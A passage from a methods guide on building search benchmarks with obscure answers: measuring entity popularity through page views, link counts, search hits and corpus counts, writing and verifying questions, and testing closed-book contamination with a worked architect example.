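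Several question sets measure popularity without using search interest. PopQA uses Wikipedia page views, EntityQuestions uses counts of Wikipedia hyperlinks, and KGHaluBench combines seven statistics. A builder who uses Google Trends should publish enough detail for others to repeat the selection, because a criterion such as "low search interest" is too vague to check. An adequate rule might be "topic identifiers, worldwide, 2021 to 2025, median weekly interest below 1% of the anchor topic, requested on 3 March 2026, with missing results recorded separately from zeros".

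### Wikipedia page views

The Wikimedia Foundation publishes the number of views of every Wikipedia article. Unlike Google Trends values, these are actual counts, so a benchmark builder can compare any two articles directly. The counts are free and can be downloaded with a script. Each article covers one entity, which removes most confusion over shared names.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, and it made page views a common measure of popularity in language model research. They sampled facts of 16 types from Wikidata, used templates to turn them into about 14,000 questions, and recorded the monthly page views of each subject entity. They tested ten models without search and correlated the logarithm of page views with whether each answer was right. The correlation was roughly 0.4 for the strongest model, a version of GPT-3, and 0.1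 for a small GPT-Neo model. Those models are long out of date, but the study showed that page views, which are free to obtain, could partly predict which questions a model would answer correctly.

That analysis uses page views for the subject of the question. For a question about who directed an obscure film, PopQA would record low popularity even if the director were world-famous. The result therefore supports choosing obscure subjects more directly than choosing obscure answers.

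The correlation also varied with the type of fact. It was relatively high for authors and directors but close to zero for countries, because models could often guess a person's country from the name. When asked for the colour of something, they tended to answer "red", whatever the object. Rare answers therefore have an advantage unrelated to training data, since a model that is guessing will seldom give them.

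An entity without its own Wikipedia article has no page views, even if people have written a lot about it. The Swedish architect Ekdahl, for example, might appear only in a paragraph of the article on Varsey, while architecture journals discuss him at length. The English count also omits readers of other editions, who could be the majority for a Swedish architect. A benchmark builder should add up views across languages and over several years, and record a missing article as missing rather than as zero views.

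### Link and sitelink counts

A benchmark builder can also measure an entity's popularity by counting the hyperlinks to its Wikipedia article, the language editions that cover it (its sitelinks), or the facts that point to it in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as connections between entities. These links accumulate over years, so a week of news coverage has little effect on them. However, they also depend on which subjects volunteer editors and database builders choose to document.

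In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 432,562 facts and counted how many had each entity as their answer, a number called the entity's in-degree. For 35,868 entities, they checked how well in-degree agreed with page views for 2024 and with how often the entity's name appeared in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles.

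| Signals compared | Correlation of logarithms | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| In-degree and mentions in text | 0.413 | 0.308 |
| In-degree and page views | 0.260 | 0.235 |
| Page views and mentions in text | 0.335 | 0.351 |

All the correlations are positive, but none is strong. On the logarithmic scale, page views account for only about 11% of the variation in mentions, so an entity that looks obscure on one signal may look popular on another.

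Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers collected the data. The broadcaster ESPN had an in-degree of at least 15 but appeared only once in the sampled articles, which suggests the sample was too small to count mentions reliably. In-degree is also biased, because the researchers had a DeepSeek model propose the facts before checking them against Wikidata, so entities the model knew well may have received more links.

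Zhang and colleagues also excluded any entity with a zero on one of the signals, which removed 40% of those they had matched to Wikidata. This suited their study of popular facts, but the excluded entities are some of the most relevant for a benchmark of rare answers.

*Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the performance of Llama 2 and Gemma models did not correlate strongly with entities' page views or the number of links to them. The models had to label statements from DBpedia, a knowledge graph with about 17 million facts drawn from Wikipedia, as true or false, or reply "I don't know".

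Several features of the study could have hidden a relationship. The researchers averaged the popularity of the two entities in each statement. If an article on Ekdahl had 200 views and the article on his birthplace, Stockholm, had a million, the average would be about half a million, and the fact would look well known. For the full graph, they also predicted each model's responses with a small classifier, trained on 4,000 labelled statements per model, instead of scoring its written answers. Some models gave almost the same response throughout, which leaves little variation to explain. Llama 2 70B, for example, answered "I don't know" to 3,536 of its 4,000 labelled statements. The result is weak evidence against using page views for open questions, but a good reason not to average the popularity of subject and answer.

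### Search-hit counts

A search engine can also estimate how many web pages contain a phrase. Unlike Google Trends, this hit count reflects what people have written rather than what they search for. A query can include two names, so the hit count for "Tomas Ekdahl" "Varsey" comes closer to the relevant document count than any measure of Ekdahl alone.

Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* An ontology is a structured list of the concepts in a field, each with a code. In the Gene Ontology, for example, the code for "kidney development" is GO:0001822. Nobody can work out the code from the name, so a model that gives the right one must have learned it. The researchers asked four models for the codes of tens of thousands of concepts and used Google's search interface to count the web pages containing both a concept's name and its code.

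GPT-4, the best of the four, got 12.7% of the Gene Ontology codes right and 37.5% of those in ICD-10, a disease classification. To compare accuracy with hit counts, the researchers sorted the concepts in each list into 50 groups from rarest to most common and calculated each group's average accuracy. The rank correlation between hit counts and accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.99, depending on the model and the list.

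Much of the gap between these figures and PopQA's far lower 0.4 comes from averaging. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 5% in the rarest of 50 equal groups to 25% in the most common. The rank correlation across the groups is 1, but across individual items the correlation between group and correctness is about 0.16. The group result shows that frequency matters on average, but a benchmark builder has to judge one entity at a time. A similar effect may help explain Li's higher correlation with page views, since Li used the share of models that knew each fact, whereas the PopQA analysis scored one model at a time.

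The study also offers some evidence that web hits reflect training data. PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, was one source of training text for Pythia, the only one of the four models with a publicly documented corpus. For the Gene Ontology, hits on the whole web and hits on PubMed had a rank correlation of about 0.80. Google does not disclose how its search engine works, and its results change over time, so a benchmark builder should save the date and the exact search. For a rare pair of names, opening the pages is safer, because five results may be five copies of one obituary or may concern a different person with the same name.

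### Counts in open corpora

A more direct measure is to count how often an entity appears in public training corpora. These counts differ little between corpora, so they are also a reasonable guide to how often it appears in private ones.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, compared such counts with page views on the same questions. They labelled the entities mentioned in English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens, using Wikipedia's own hyperlinks, software that matches names to entities, and software that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. They then divided the text into about 10.5 million chunks, the passages that a model processes one at a time, and trained models with up to a billion parameters on them. They therefore knew exactly which entities appeared together in each model's training chunks.

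On PopQA, they compared accuracy with five signals: page views for the subject, page views for the answer, and counts of chunks mentioning the subject, the answer, and both. The number of chunks mentioning both had the strongest relationship with accuracy. It was also the best signal for three small models that other groups had trained on much broader data, even though the counts came from Wikipedia alone. This agrees with the results of Kandpal and colleagues. Both studies used models far smaller than today's best, which probably need fewer relevant documents before they are likely to recall a fact.

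Gottesman and colleagues needed eight high-end graphics processors for five days to label the text. Most builders will search for names as plain strings instead, which is much less accurate because a name like "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal. When the researchers looked for chunks about 1,000 entities, more than 97% of the chunks they found through their labels were about the right entity. When they searched for each entity's main name with matching capitals, that share was as low as 84%. Adding nicknames and ignoring capitals reduced it to as low as 27%, because the extra names brought in more wrong matches than right ones.

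A string search can also miss documents, which is the more dangerous error for a benchmark. If the corpus has Ekdahl under "T. Ekdahl" or in an Arabic transliteration, his count will be too low. The builder can retrieve every document that contains any form of the rarer name, then check which ones are about the subject. If the answer is suitable, there should be few enough documents for a person to read them and remove any about a namesake. If there are thousands, either the name is too common for this method or the entity is not obscure.

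### Asking a model how familiar an entity is

A builder could also ask a language model to rate how well known each entity is, perhaps from 1 to 10. This costs little and works for entities that have no Wikipedia article. A model trained on a wide range of text might also recognise someone whom people write about but rarely look up.

Models differ greatly in how readily they say they don't know something. For their benchmark *KGHaluBench* (2026), Robertson, Liang and colleagues asked 25 models about randomly selected Wikidata entities and told them to say so if they did not know an entity well enough to answer. GPT-4.1 mini declined 0.4% of the questions, while GPT-5 mini declined 49.7%. This gap is much more likely to come from how OpenAI trained the models to handle uncertainty than from what they know. Among the Llama 2 models that Liu and colleagues tested, the 13-billion-parameter version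 replied "I don't know" to 104 of 4,000 statements, and the largest version did so for 3,536.

These experiments measured refusals to answer, but fame ratings probably have the same weakness. A model may give Tomas Ekdahl a 2 because it does not recognise the name, or a 6 because the name sounds like an architect's. Using one model's ratings also favours entities that that model does not recognise but another might. Ratings are best used to reject entities. If any of several models claims to recognise an entity and can state a correct fact about it, the builder should drop it.

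### Present curiosity and accumulated text

Search interest and page views measure attention over a certain period, but a pretraining corpus contains text written over many years, so the attention an entity gets can differ greatly from the amount of text about it. In Urman and colleagues' archive of more than 7.6 million surges in searches, the median surge lasted 3.3 hours and the longest less than two days. A contestant on a television show may be among the most searched people in a country for an evening but leave little text.

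Search data can make a well-documented entity look obscure, which is worse for a benchmark than making an obscure entity look well known. Few people now search for a minor nineteenth-century botanist, but digitised books, museum catalogues and lists of plant names may mention that botanist thousands of times. A large model can then know the answer even though Google Trends returns no data and the Wikipedia article has few readers. The same can be true of academic authors, small villages and obsolete machines. Extending the search data to five or ten years reduces the effect of short surges but cannot show how much people wrote about an entity before then.

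Searches can also rise for reasons unrelated to the fact in the question. Search interest in 5G rose in 2020 when people claimed that it caused COVID-19, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues subtracted the 2019 average to isolate the effect of the rumour. A benchmark builder instead wants the ordinary level of interest, which the median week reflects better than the peak or the average.

Text counts can miss recent fame, because a public corpus stops at a certain date. Someone who became famous a year later will look obscure in it, although newer models may have been trained on hundreds of articles about them. Text counts should still carry the most weight, but recent searches and page views can help identify entities that became well known after the corpus was collected.

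### A rule for combining signals

Robertson and colleagues estimated question difficulty by combining seven statistics about each entity, with weights learned from data: page views, sitelinks, neighbours in the knowledge graph, identifiers in other databases, the length of its Wikipedia article, and the numbers of statements and references in Wikidata. The estimate also took account of the type of entity and the facts requested. They fitted the weights on 70% of 51,000 scored answers from 34 models. On the remaining answers, the estimate's rank correlation with the models' scores was −0.40, so questions rated harder tended to receive lower scores, but the estimate was often wrong about individual questions. They also skipped any entity with a missing statistic, and these are likely to be among the most obscure.

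A weighted sum has a further disadvantage for choosing rare answers, because low values on several signals can hide a high value on another. Since it is worse to accept a well-known entity than to reject an obscure one, the builder should go by the signal on which the entity looks most popular. The first step is to draw a few hundred random entities of the same type, such as architects, and find the candidate's percentile among them on each signal. If $r_k$ is the percentile on signal $k$, the entity's score is

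$$R = \max_k r_k$$

and the builder keeps the entity only if $R$ is below a fixed limit, such as 30. Comparing like with like matters because the same number of sitelinks can mean different things for a journal and a town.

Suppose Ekdahl is at the 8th percentile of architects for page views, the 12th for hyperlinks and the 55th for documents in a public corpus. The average is 25, so a rule based on the average would accept him. The maximum rule gives him a score of 55 and rejects him, unless someone reads the documents and finds that most are about another Tomas Ekdahl. A missing value is left out of the calculation rather than counted as zero. If Google Trends returns nothing for him, he still needs a low count in a corpus or on the web to qualify.

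The builder should then count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, and set a separate limit for that count, because an architect who is obscure by every general measure can still be named on every page about a famous lighthouse. The right limits depend on model size. A builder can start with a guess and tighten the limits if current models answer too many trial questions without search.

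## Selecting the answers and writing the questions

Popularity signals help a builder rank entities, but before writing questions and checking answers, the builder also has to decide what the test measures, which entity in each question needs to be rare, and how rare it should be. LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 human-written questions released in May 2026, is a good example because its builders published their rules for most of these steps.

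### What the test measures

Rare answers are most useful in tests of web search such as LiveBrowseComp, where a model should not know the answers in advance but a patient person should be able to find them online. A test of knowledge needs both common and rare answers, because nearly every model would score close to zero on the rarest ones alone, and the scores would not show which models know more. A test of reasoning may not need real entities at all, because its builder can supply documents about invented people and places.

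### Which entity has to be rare

A rare answer gives little protection if the clues make it easy to guess. One example in *LiveBrowseComp* asks for a software product with a newly disclosed security flaw. According to the clues, the product's name comes from a term related to labour, the World Health Organization once published a report on that term, and the developer is a Canadian company with a nest-building bird in its name. The answer is WorkTime. The flaw is recent, but none of these clues depends on it, so a model that already knows the company could name the product without searching.

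A chain of obscure facts can also lead to a common answer. For *MINTQA*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) joined up to four Wikidata facts into a chain and had GPT-4o write a question about each. In the larger of their two question sets, the answers to 4,664 three-step questions contain only 228 different words, while the answers to 5,894 single-step questions contain 3,398. Many of the three-step answers are presumably countries, languages and other things a model could guess.

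Hiding the name of a famous subject doesn't help much either. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) presents software that picks an entity from a knowledge graph, describes it without naming it, and asks for a calculation based on its properties. In the paper's running example, the solver has to identify a mountain as Mount Fuji and then calculate the air pressure there. The software looks for clues that apply to few other entities, but one such clue, having hosted the 1964 Olympics, identifies Tokyo at once. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the hidden entity in 86% of the questions but gave the right final answer in only about 20%, mostly because it used slightly wrong figures for the entity's properties. The exact numbers protect these questions from contamination, since the entities are often well known.

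In a search test, each question must depend on at least one rare fact, and its answer should be hard to guess. One rare fact is enough, because a model that cannot recall it has to search, whatever else it knows. In the Varsey question, that fact is the connection between Ekdahl and the lighthouse.

The subject can even be famous. In *InfoDeepSeek*, Xi, Lin and colleagues (2025) ask where a comedian who became the 50th president of a certain country got his master's degree. The English Wikipedia article on the comedian, Jimmy Morales of Guatemala, mentions a degree from one university, but the full answer includes a second degree from another, which the researchers found on an archived Spanish page.

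Longer chains need a check for shortcuts. He, Hu and colleagues reject a chain if a single Wikidata fact connects two entities that the solver is supposed to connect in several steps. This check misses shortcuts outside Wikidata, since a newspaper article could still mention both ends of the chain in one sentence.

### Drawing the candidate pool

LiveBrowseComp draws candidates from six continuously updated databases covering world news, films and television, video games, software security flaws, sports matches and earthquakes. Each record has a date, which made it possible to discard any event whose main facts were available more than 90 days earlier. The limit is 90 days because that is longer than the usual delay before new text enters a training corpus. The paper describes this limit as approximate, since some facts leak early and models have different training cutoffs.

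He, Hu and colleagues found recent facts by comparing two copies of Wikidata, from June 2021 and June 2024. They labelled a fact "new" if it appeared only in the later copy. This method takes little effort and works on a large scale, but a fact may be added to Wikidata long after it was first published. If a volunteer added Ekdahl's date of birth in 2023, it would count as new even though it had appeared in his obituary decades earlier.

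People can also look for obscure facts directly. The annotators for InfoDeepSeek started from "anchor knowledge", facts that models are unlikely to get right without a deeper search. They often found these facts in languages other than English, for example by comparing versions of the same Wikipedia article in different languages. They then connected each fact to more ordinary ones to make a longer question. The 245 questions cover 19 languages, so English page views would understate how well known some of the answers are.

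### Checking what a "long-tail" score rewards

The recency rule does not remove widely reported events, so the LiveBrowseComp team also gave each candidate a score meant to measure obscurity. The scoring rules differ between databases.

| Source | What raises the score | Score required |
|---|---|---|
| World news | Wide audience, famous people or places, large impact | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| Films and television | Few votes, low popularity, no box-office revenue | At least 2.5 |
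| Video games | Few ratings, few users listing it, no Metacritic score | At least 2.5 |
| Software flaws | High severity, available exploit, many references, only one product affected | At least 2.0 |
| Sports matches | Finals and championships, large crowds, any sport except football | At least 1.5 |
| Earthquakes | High magnitude, tsunami alerts, reports from people who felt it | At least 1.5 |

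The rules for films and games select obscure titles. The news filter instead favors prominent stories, which score higher, but its upper limit of 4.0 removes global headlines. It was by far the most selective filter, reducing 459,000 articles to about 1,000.

The last three scores mostly reward prominence and set no upper limit on it. A software flaw gets the most points for severity if it rates at least 9 out of 10 on the standard scale. An earthquake gets the most points for a magnitude of 7 or above, although the team says it wanted earthquakes that were "felt but not catastrophic". A sports match gets extra points for a crowd of more than 50,000. A match in any sport other than football also gets a bonus of 1.5 points, which is the score required to pass, so the final of a world championship in another sport could pass easily.

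These rules may be reasonable, since prominent events have more sources and are easier to write questions about. But they make the "long-tail" label misleading for half of the databases. Models probably score low on these three without search more because the events are recent than because they are obscure. Recency will offer less protection as newer models train on text about the same events. The training data for a 2027 model will likely include many accounts of a magnitude 7 earthquake from early 2026, but perhaps none of an eight-minute documentary from the same month.

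The easiest way to catch this problem is to sort the candidates by score and read the top and bottom of the list. If a championship final ranks as more obscure than a second-division match, the score needs fixing.

### Other rules for selecting rare facts

MINTQA measures the popularity of facts, which matches what models remember better than the popularity of entities does. Software extracts statements with a subject, a relation and an object from Wikipedia, and a fact's popularity is the number of times its statement occurs. This count is probably too low for many facts, because it covers only one website and the software will miss some sentences. The benchmark also deliberately mixes popular and unpopular facts, so a question from it is not necessarily obscure.

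The questions in *VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) start from something visible in a photograph and follow a chain of Wikidata facts to the answer. A language model rates how familiar each candidate entity is from 0 to 1, and the researchers remove any rated 0.4 or higher. On their scale, a small village is 0 and a well-known city is 0.5. They apply this limit along the whole chain, which is stricter than applying it only to the answer. However, the model is told to rate how familiar an entity is to an average educated person, which is different from how much text about it appears in a model's training data. The filter also seems to miss some familiar names, since the answer to one published example is Weimar.

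The InfoDeepSeek annotators labelled about three-quarters of the questions as long-tail, meaning that the fact or entity was obscure and hard to find online, but they had no numerical limit for deciding this. People can notice things that a popularity signal misses, but another team applying the same rule might get different results. The annotators also tried each question on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, letting each model search once. They discarded a question only if both models answered correctly, so a question that one model could answer might remain.

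Lee and colleagues set a minimum level of prominence in one of their five subject areas, geography, where an entity needed articles in at least 20 language editions of Wikipedia. This makes sense if the questions need reliable figures for height, area or population, but Li's results suggest that it selects the entities models know best. To remove questions that were too easy, they instead had a model try each one, first from memory and then with tools.

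These rules protect different things, so "long-tail" means different things in different benchmarks. Comparing benchmarks requires knowing whether the label describes the answer, the subject or a fact that connects them, and whether it was assigned using a count, by a person or by a model.

### Choosing the limit

If the limit is too loose, the benchmark will include many answers that models already know, but if it is too strict, the remaining entities may have only one source, which could be wrong. The question about Jimmy Morales has this weakness. A model has to name both of his universities to get credit, and the page that mentions his second degree appears to come from his own website. A model that found only the degree on Wikipedia would fail.

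Requiring a minimum amount of documentation helps prevent this. LiveBrowseComp found that news articles scoring below 2.0 were mostly spam or junk pages. For films, it required a description, at least three cast members and an entry in IMDb or Wikidata, although its own example, a film in which one artist directs and gives all the performances, seems to break the cast rule. A database entry is weak evidence because it may repeat whatever the film's makers submitted.

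The upper limit can also be stricter than it looks. Under the maximum rule, an entity has to be below the limit on every popularity signal. Suppose the limit is the 30th percentile and there are three signals. If they agreed perfectly, 30% of entities would pass. If they were unrelated, the share would be

$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

or 2.7%. Real signals agree weakly, so the true share is somewhere between these figures. A builder who adds a fourth signal without loosening the limit may end up with very few candidates.

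The builder can set the limit from a small trial instead of guessing. The trial groups candidate facts by how many documents in a public corpus mention both the subject and the answer, and takes about 100 from each group. For each group, the builder then measures the share of answers that current models know, $k$, and the share of facts with at least two independent sources, $s$. If these are unrelated, the usable share of the group is $(1-k)s$. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

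| Documents mentioning both | Known to models | Two independent sources | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 3–10 | 5% | 65% | 62% |
| 11–50 | 15% | 90% | 77% |
| More than 50 | 45% | 98% | 54% |

The group with 11–50 documents gives the most usable questions today. For a benchmark that has to last several years, the group with 3–10 is a better choice. The builder can remove the answers that current models have memorized, but larger models will memorize more of the rest, probably starting with the best documented. Answers from the group with 1–2 documents would be even less likely to be memorized, but four-fifths of that group's facts would fail the source check.

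### Writing the question

LiveBrowseComp's question writers first had to show that they could search. Each tried ten questions from BrowseComp, the older search benchmark, and had to solve at least two. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. Each writer then received an event from one of the six databases and researched it online. Their question had to take several steps to solve and have one short answer. The answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question itself. At least one clue had to come from the previous 90 days. The writers recorded every page they visited and listed the evidence that led from the question to the answer.

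Language models can write questions much more cheaply, but a model can't do all the checking those questions need. He, Hu and colleagues had a model answer each MINTQA question given the source text, and rewrote a question up to three times if the model got it wrong. This process removed only 205 examples and left 28,366. It can show that a question matches its source, but not that the source is right or that no other answer fits. In DRBencher, people reviewed 354 questions that had passed the automatic checks and rejected 86 (24%).

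Of those 86 questions, 19 contained claims that the model had made up or exaggerated. For example, when a database recorded that a compound had been found in an organism, the model wrote that the organism produced it. In four others, the model attached a fact to the wrong entity. According to Wikidata, the Nufenen Pass is in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but the model wrote that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps. Errors like these are harder to notice when the entity is obscure, because the reviewer may know nothing about it beyond the question.

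The writer also has to make sure the clues do not reveal the answer. Lee and colleagues rejected questions that contained the answer's name. A simple program can do this, but it would miss a hint such as "an architect whose surname means oak valley", which lets a model work out "Ekdahl" from Swedish vocabulary. He, Yue and colleagues looked for such hints by giving a model the text of each question without the photograph. This check found a shortcut in 27.1% of the questions they tested. They rewrote these questions up to three times and discarded any that still had a shortcut.

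They also removed the clues one at a time to see whether the answer could still be found, and found unnecessary clues in 18.6% of the questions that reached this check. This test would be useful for text-only benchmarks too. In the WorkTime question, a builder could remove the reference to the security flaw and see whether a model with a search tool still found the product. If it did, the question would not depend on the recent fact.

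### Checking the answer

The reviewer first has to check that no other answer fits. LiveBrowseComp ran four models with search tools eight times each on every question and collected all of their answers. Reviewers then compared each answer with every clue and removed the question if any alternative fitted. This catches an alternative only if a model finds it, which is less likely when the alternative is also obscure. Reviewers should therefore search for other answers themselves, especially when the clues describe a large category, such as short films about exile.

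The answer also has to be verifiable from public sources. For each LiveBrowseComp question, three reviewers independently opened every page in the writer's evidence and checked that it supported the answer. A fourth reviewer resolved any disagreements. For example, one reviewer might reject a question because a source page no longer loads, and the fourth would then have to look for the same fact elsewhere. Saving a copy of each page when the question is written would avoid some of these disputes.

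Having several reviewers matters because they often disagree. In a sample of 159 DRBencher questions, two experts gave the same verdict on 76.1%. Most of the questions were valid, so the experts would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was only 0.30, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One of the researchers then reviewed all the verdicts and made the final decisions.

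A reviewer who has seen the answer to a question can confirm it even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Three other people tried to solve each LiveBrowseComp question, but the team used their attempts to filter out easy questions, removing any that one of them solved within 30 minutes. A question can pass this check because it is difficult or because it contains a false clue. In a separate trial, people solved about 31% of the questions. The team could reasonably have required at least one person to find the answer unaided, with no time limit, before accepting a question.

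Finally, the answer has to stay the same over time. The LiveBrowseComp team removed facts that change gradually, such as box-office totals, league standings and chart positions. Old or incorrect database values caused 30 of the 86 rejections in DRBencher, and 22 of those 30 were financial questions, where company figures change every quarter. Adding a date to the question can fix this, and the InfoDeepSeek annotators did so. For example, the answer to "Who is the president?" stays the same if the question includes the year.

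A date does not help if sources later correct the fact. This risk is greater for an obscure building than for a famous one, because historians may not have studied the obscure one closely. The benchmark's builder should record when each answer was last checked and check it again before publishing a new version.

### From 1,000 candidates to 62 questions

Suppose a builder wants to test search with questions about who designed particular buildings. The pool has 1,000 architects, drawn from Wikidata and a register of protected Nordic buildings. Many architects in the register have no Wikipedia article, so an unusually large share of the pool falls within the popularity limit. The numbers are invented, but the maximum rule and the 3–10 document range come from the trial above.

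| Step | Lost | Left | Typical reason for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicate entries | 60 | 940 | One architect appears under two spellings |
| Apply the popularity limit | 650 | 290 | At least one signal is above the 30th percentile |
| Remove facts with more than 10 documents | 48 | 242 | An obscure architect designed a famous building |
| Remove facts with fewer than 3 documents | 42 | 200 | Only a register entry mentions both |
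| Require two independent sources | 70 | 130 | Every page copies the same obituary |
| Remove disputed facts | 13 | 117 | Two books credit different architects |
| Write the questions | 21 | 96 | Any useful clue reveals the name |
| Search for other answers | 14 | 82 | A second building fits the description |
| Remove clues one at a time | 9 | 73 | The answer is obvious without the rare fact |
| Have someone solve each question unaided | 11 | 62 | Nobody can find the answer |

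Tomas Ekdahl is at first over the popularity limit, at the 55th percentile. When the builder excludes documents about a footballer with the same name, he drops to the 20th percentile and passes. The six remaining documents all mention the lighthouse. Four are copies of his obituary, but the local history of Varsey used the harbour board's records, so the fact has two independent sources.

The original question, "Who designed the lighthouse on the island of Varsey?", is too easy for a search test because the first result might contain the answer. The writer replaces the island's name with a description of an island that lost its only school and got its first ferry service in 1968. A reviewer finds another island that fits, so the writer adds that a herring cannery once stood beside the harbour. Another reviewer learns that a different architect rebuilt the tower in 1954, so the writer changes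 "the lighthouse" to "the original lighthouse". Someone who has not seen the answer then finds Ekdahl's name after 50 minutes.

Most of the 1,000 architects drop out because they are too well known, which software can check with little human effort. The later steps remove fewer candidates but take far more work, since people have to read the sources and attempt the questions. The builder ends up with 62 questions, or 6.2% of the pool, before testing whether models already know any of the answers. At that rate, a benchmark of 500 questions would need about 8,000 candidates.

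## Testing whether models already know the answers

The 62 architecture questions passed every popularity limit, but a model may still have learned some of the answers. The builder can check this directly by giving current models a closed-book test. The test takes little time or money, but the result depends heavily on its setup.

### Setting up a closed-book test

*LiveBrowseComp* tested every model without tools and with the same instructions. Each model had to rely on its own knowledge, check each clue and commit to its best candidate, making an "educated guess" if unsure. Each model answered every question four times, independently. Another model then compared the responses with the reference answer, accepting abbreviations and alternative names but not partly correct answers.

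Each question needs several attempts because a model may produce a partly memorized name only some of the time. If it produces the name in 30% of attempts, a single attempt misses it 70% of the time, four attempts all miss it 24% of the time, and eight attempts all miss it 6% of the time. Pass@4 is the share of questions with at least one correct answer in four attempts, and avg@4 is the average accuracy over those attempts. Pass@4 is the better measure for finding questions a model may already be able to answer.

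The builder should also let the model reason before it answers. LiveBrowseComp tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning off but the Kimi and GLM models with it on. DeepSeek's 20.4% on BrowseComp is probably an underestimate, since reasoning nearly tripled its score on one of Li's tiers.

A test also underestimates what a model knows when its answer key is too narrow. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses 1,094 closed-book questions about little-known facts to test whether models can recall the different verified accounts of each fact. If two books credit different architects with a building and the key lists only one architect, a model that learned the other will appear not to know the answer. Removing disputed facts, as in the worked example, avoids this problem.

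### Making the model guess

The instruction to guess matters because some models decline to answer far more often than others. The best figures on this come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described the company's benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate" for each model:

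$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis reports a rate that shows roughly how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and about 2% wrongly, so it declined or only partly answered the other half.

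The rate can also change without much change in what a model knows. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, although the newer model's accuracy was only modestly higher. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium.

Suppose two models are each sure of the correct answers to 30 of 300 questions, and their best guesses are right on another 30. Under an ordinary prompt, the model that always guesses scores 20%, while the one that declines when unsure scores 10%. With a search tool, both can start from the same 60 correct names. The benchmark builder would therefore underestimate what the cautious model already knew and overestimate how much searching helped it. Requiring a best guess from both models removes most of the difference.

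Some models still fail to answer. When a GLM or Kimi model ran out of space while reasoning, LiveBrowseComp cut the reasoning short and had the model continue from where the answer should begin. Benchmark builders should at least count blank responses separately and rerun those questions.

### Allowing for luck

Forced guesses are sometimes right by chance, and extra attempts make this more likely. If each guess has a 0.5% chance of being right, the expected number of questions answered correctly at least once in four attempts is

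$$300 \times (1 - 0.995^4) \approx 6$$

A pass@4 score of 2% on 300 questions could come entirely from lucky guesses, so the benchmark's builder needs to estimate what a model would score if it knew nothing about the rare facts.

One way to get this baseline is to remove the rare fact from each question. For the Varsey question, the stripped version might ask for an architect who designed a lighthouse on a small Nordic island. If models do as well on the stripped questions as on the full ones, their scores are not evidence that they know the specific facts. The builder may still want to replace any question that models often answer correctly in its stripped form, since it is too easy to guess. Consistency is another clue. A model that names Tomas Ekdahl in all four attempts probably knows something about him, whereas one correct name among four different ones could be luck.

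In multiple-choice tests the baseline is easier to calculate. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

An accuracy of 40% then corresponds to knowing only 20% of the answers. The formula overestimates knowledge if a model can rule out some of the options without knowing the fact.

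### What a score of zero shows

Even if a model gets nothing right, it may know a few answers to questions of the same kind. If it knows a share $p$ of them, the chance that it answers none of $n$ randomly chosen questions is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is about 1% for 300 questions and 4.7% for the 62 architecture questions. The four answers to each question depend on the same stored knowledge, so running 300 questions four times does not give 1,200 independent results.

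The bound applies only to the model, prompt and settings that the builder tested. It also requires that nobody used the same results to choose the questions. If a builder deletes every question that a model answered correctly, that model's score on the rest is automatically zero. A second run on the remaining questions would be more informative, since it could catch answers that the model recalls only some of the time.

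### LiveBrowseComp's results

LiveBrowseComp first tested six models without tools on four existing benchmarks. Pass@4 averaged 38.9%, with Kimi K2.6 reaching 62.0% on a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp and MiniMax M2.5 reaching 44.5% on BrowseComp itself. One of the four benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, is meant to test expert knowledge and reasoning, so high scores without tools are not a flaw there.

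The scores of below 2% on LiveBrowseComp amount to at most six or seven of the 335 questions, few enough for luck to explain.

The team also tested how models perform when they can search but cannot find the evidence. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a selection of BrowseComp questions with a fixed library of labelled documents, and removed every document that supported an answer. The table combines these results with scores from ordinary web search. The first two columns show pass@4 on BrowseComp-Plus, and the others show avg@4.

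| Model | No tools | Search, evidence removed | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
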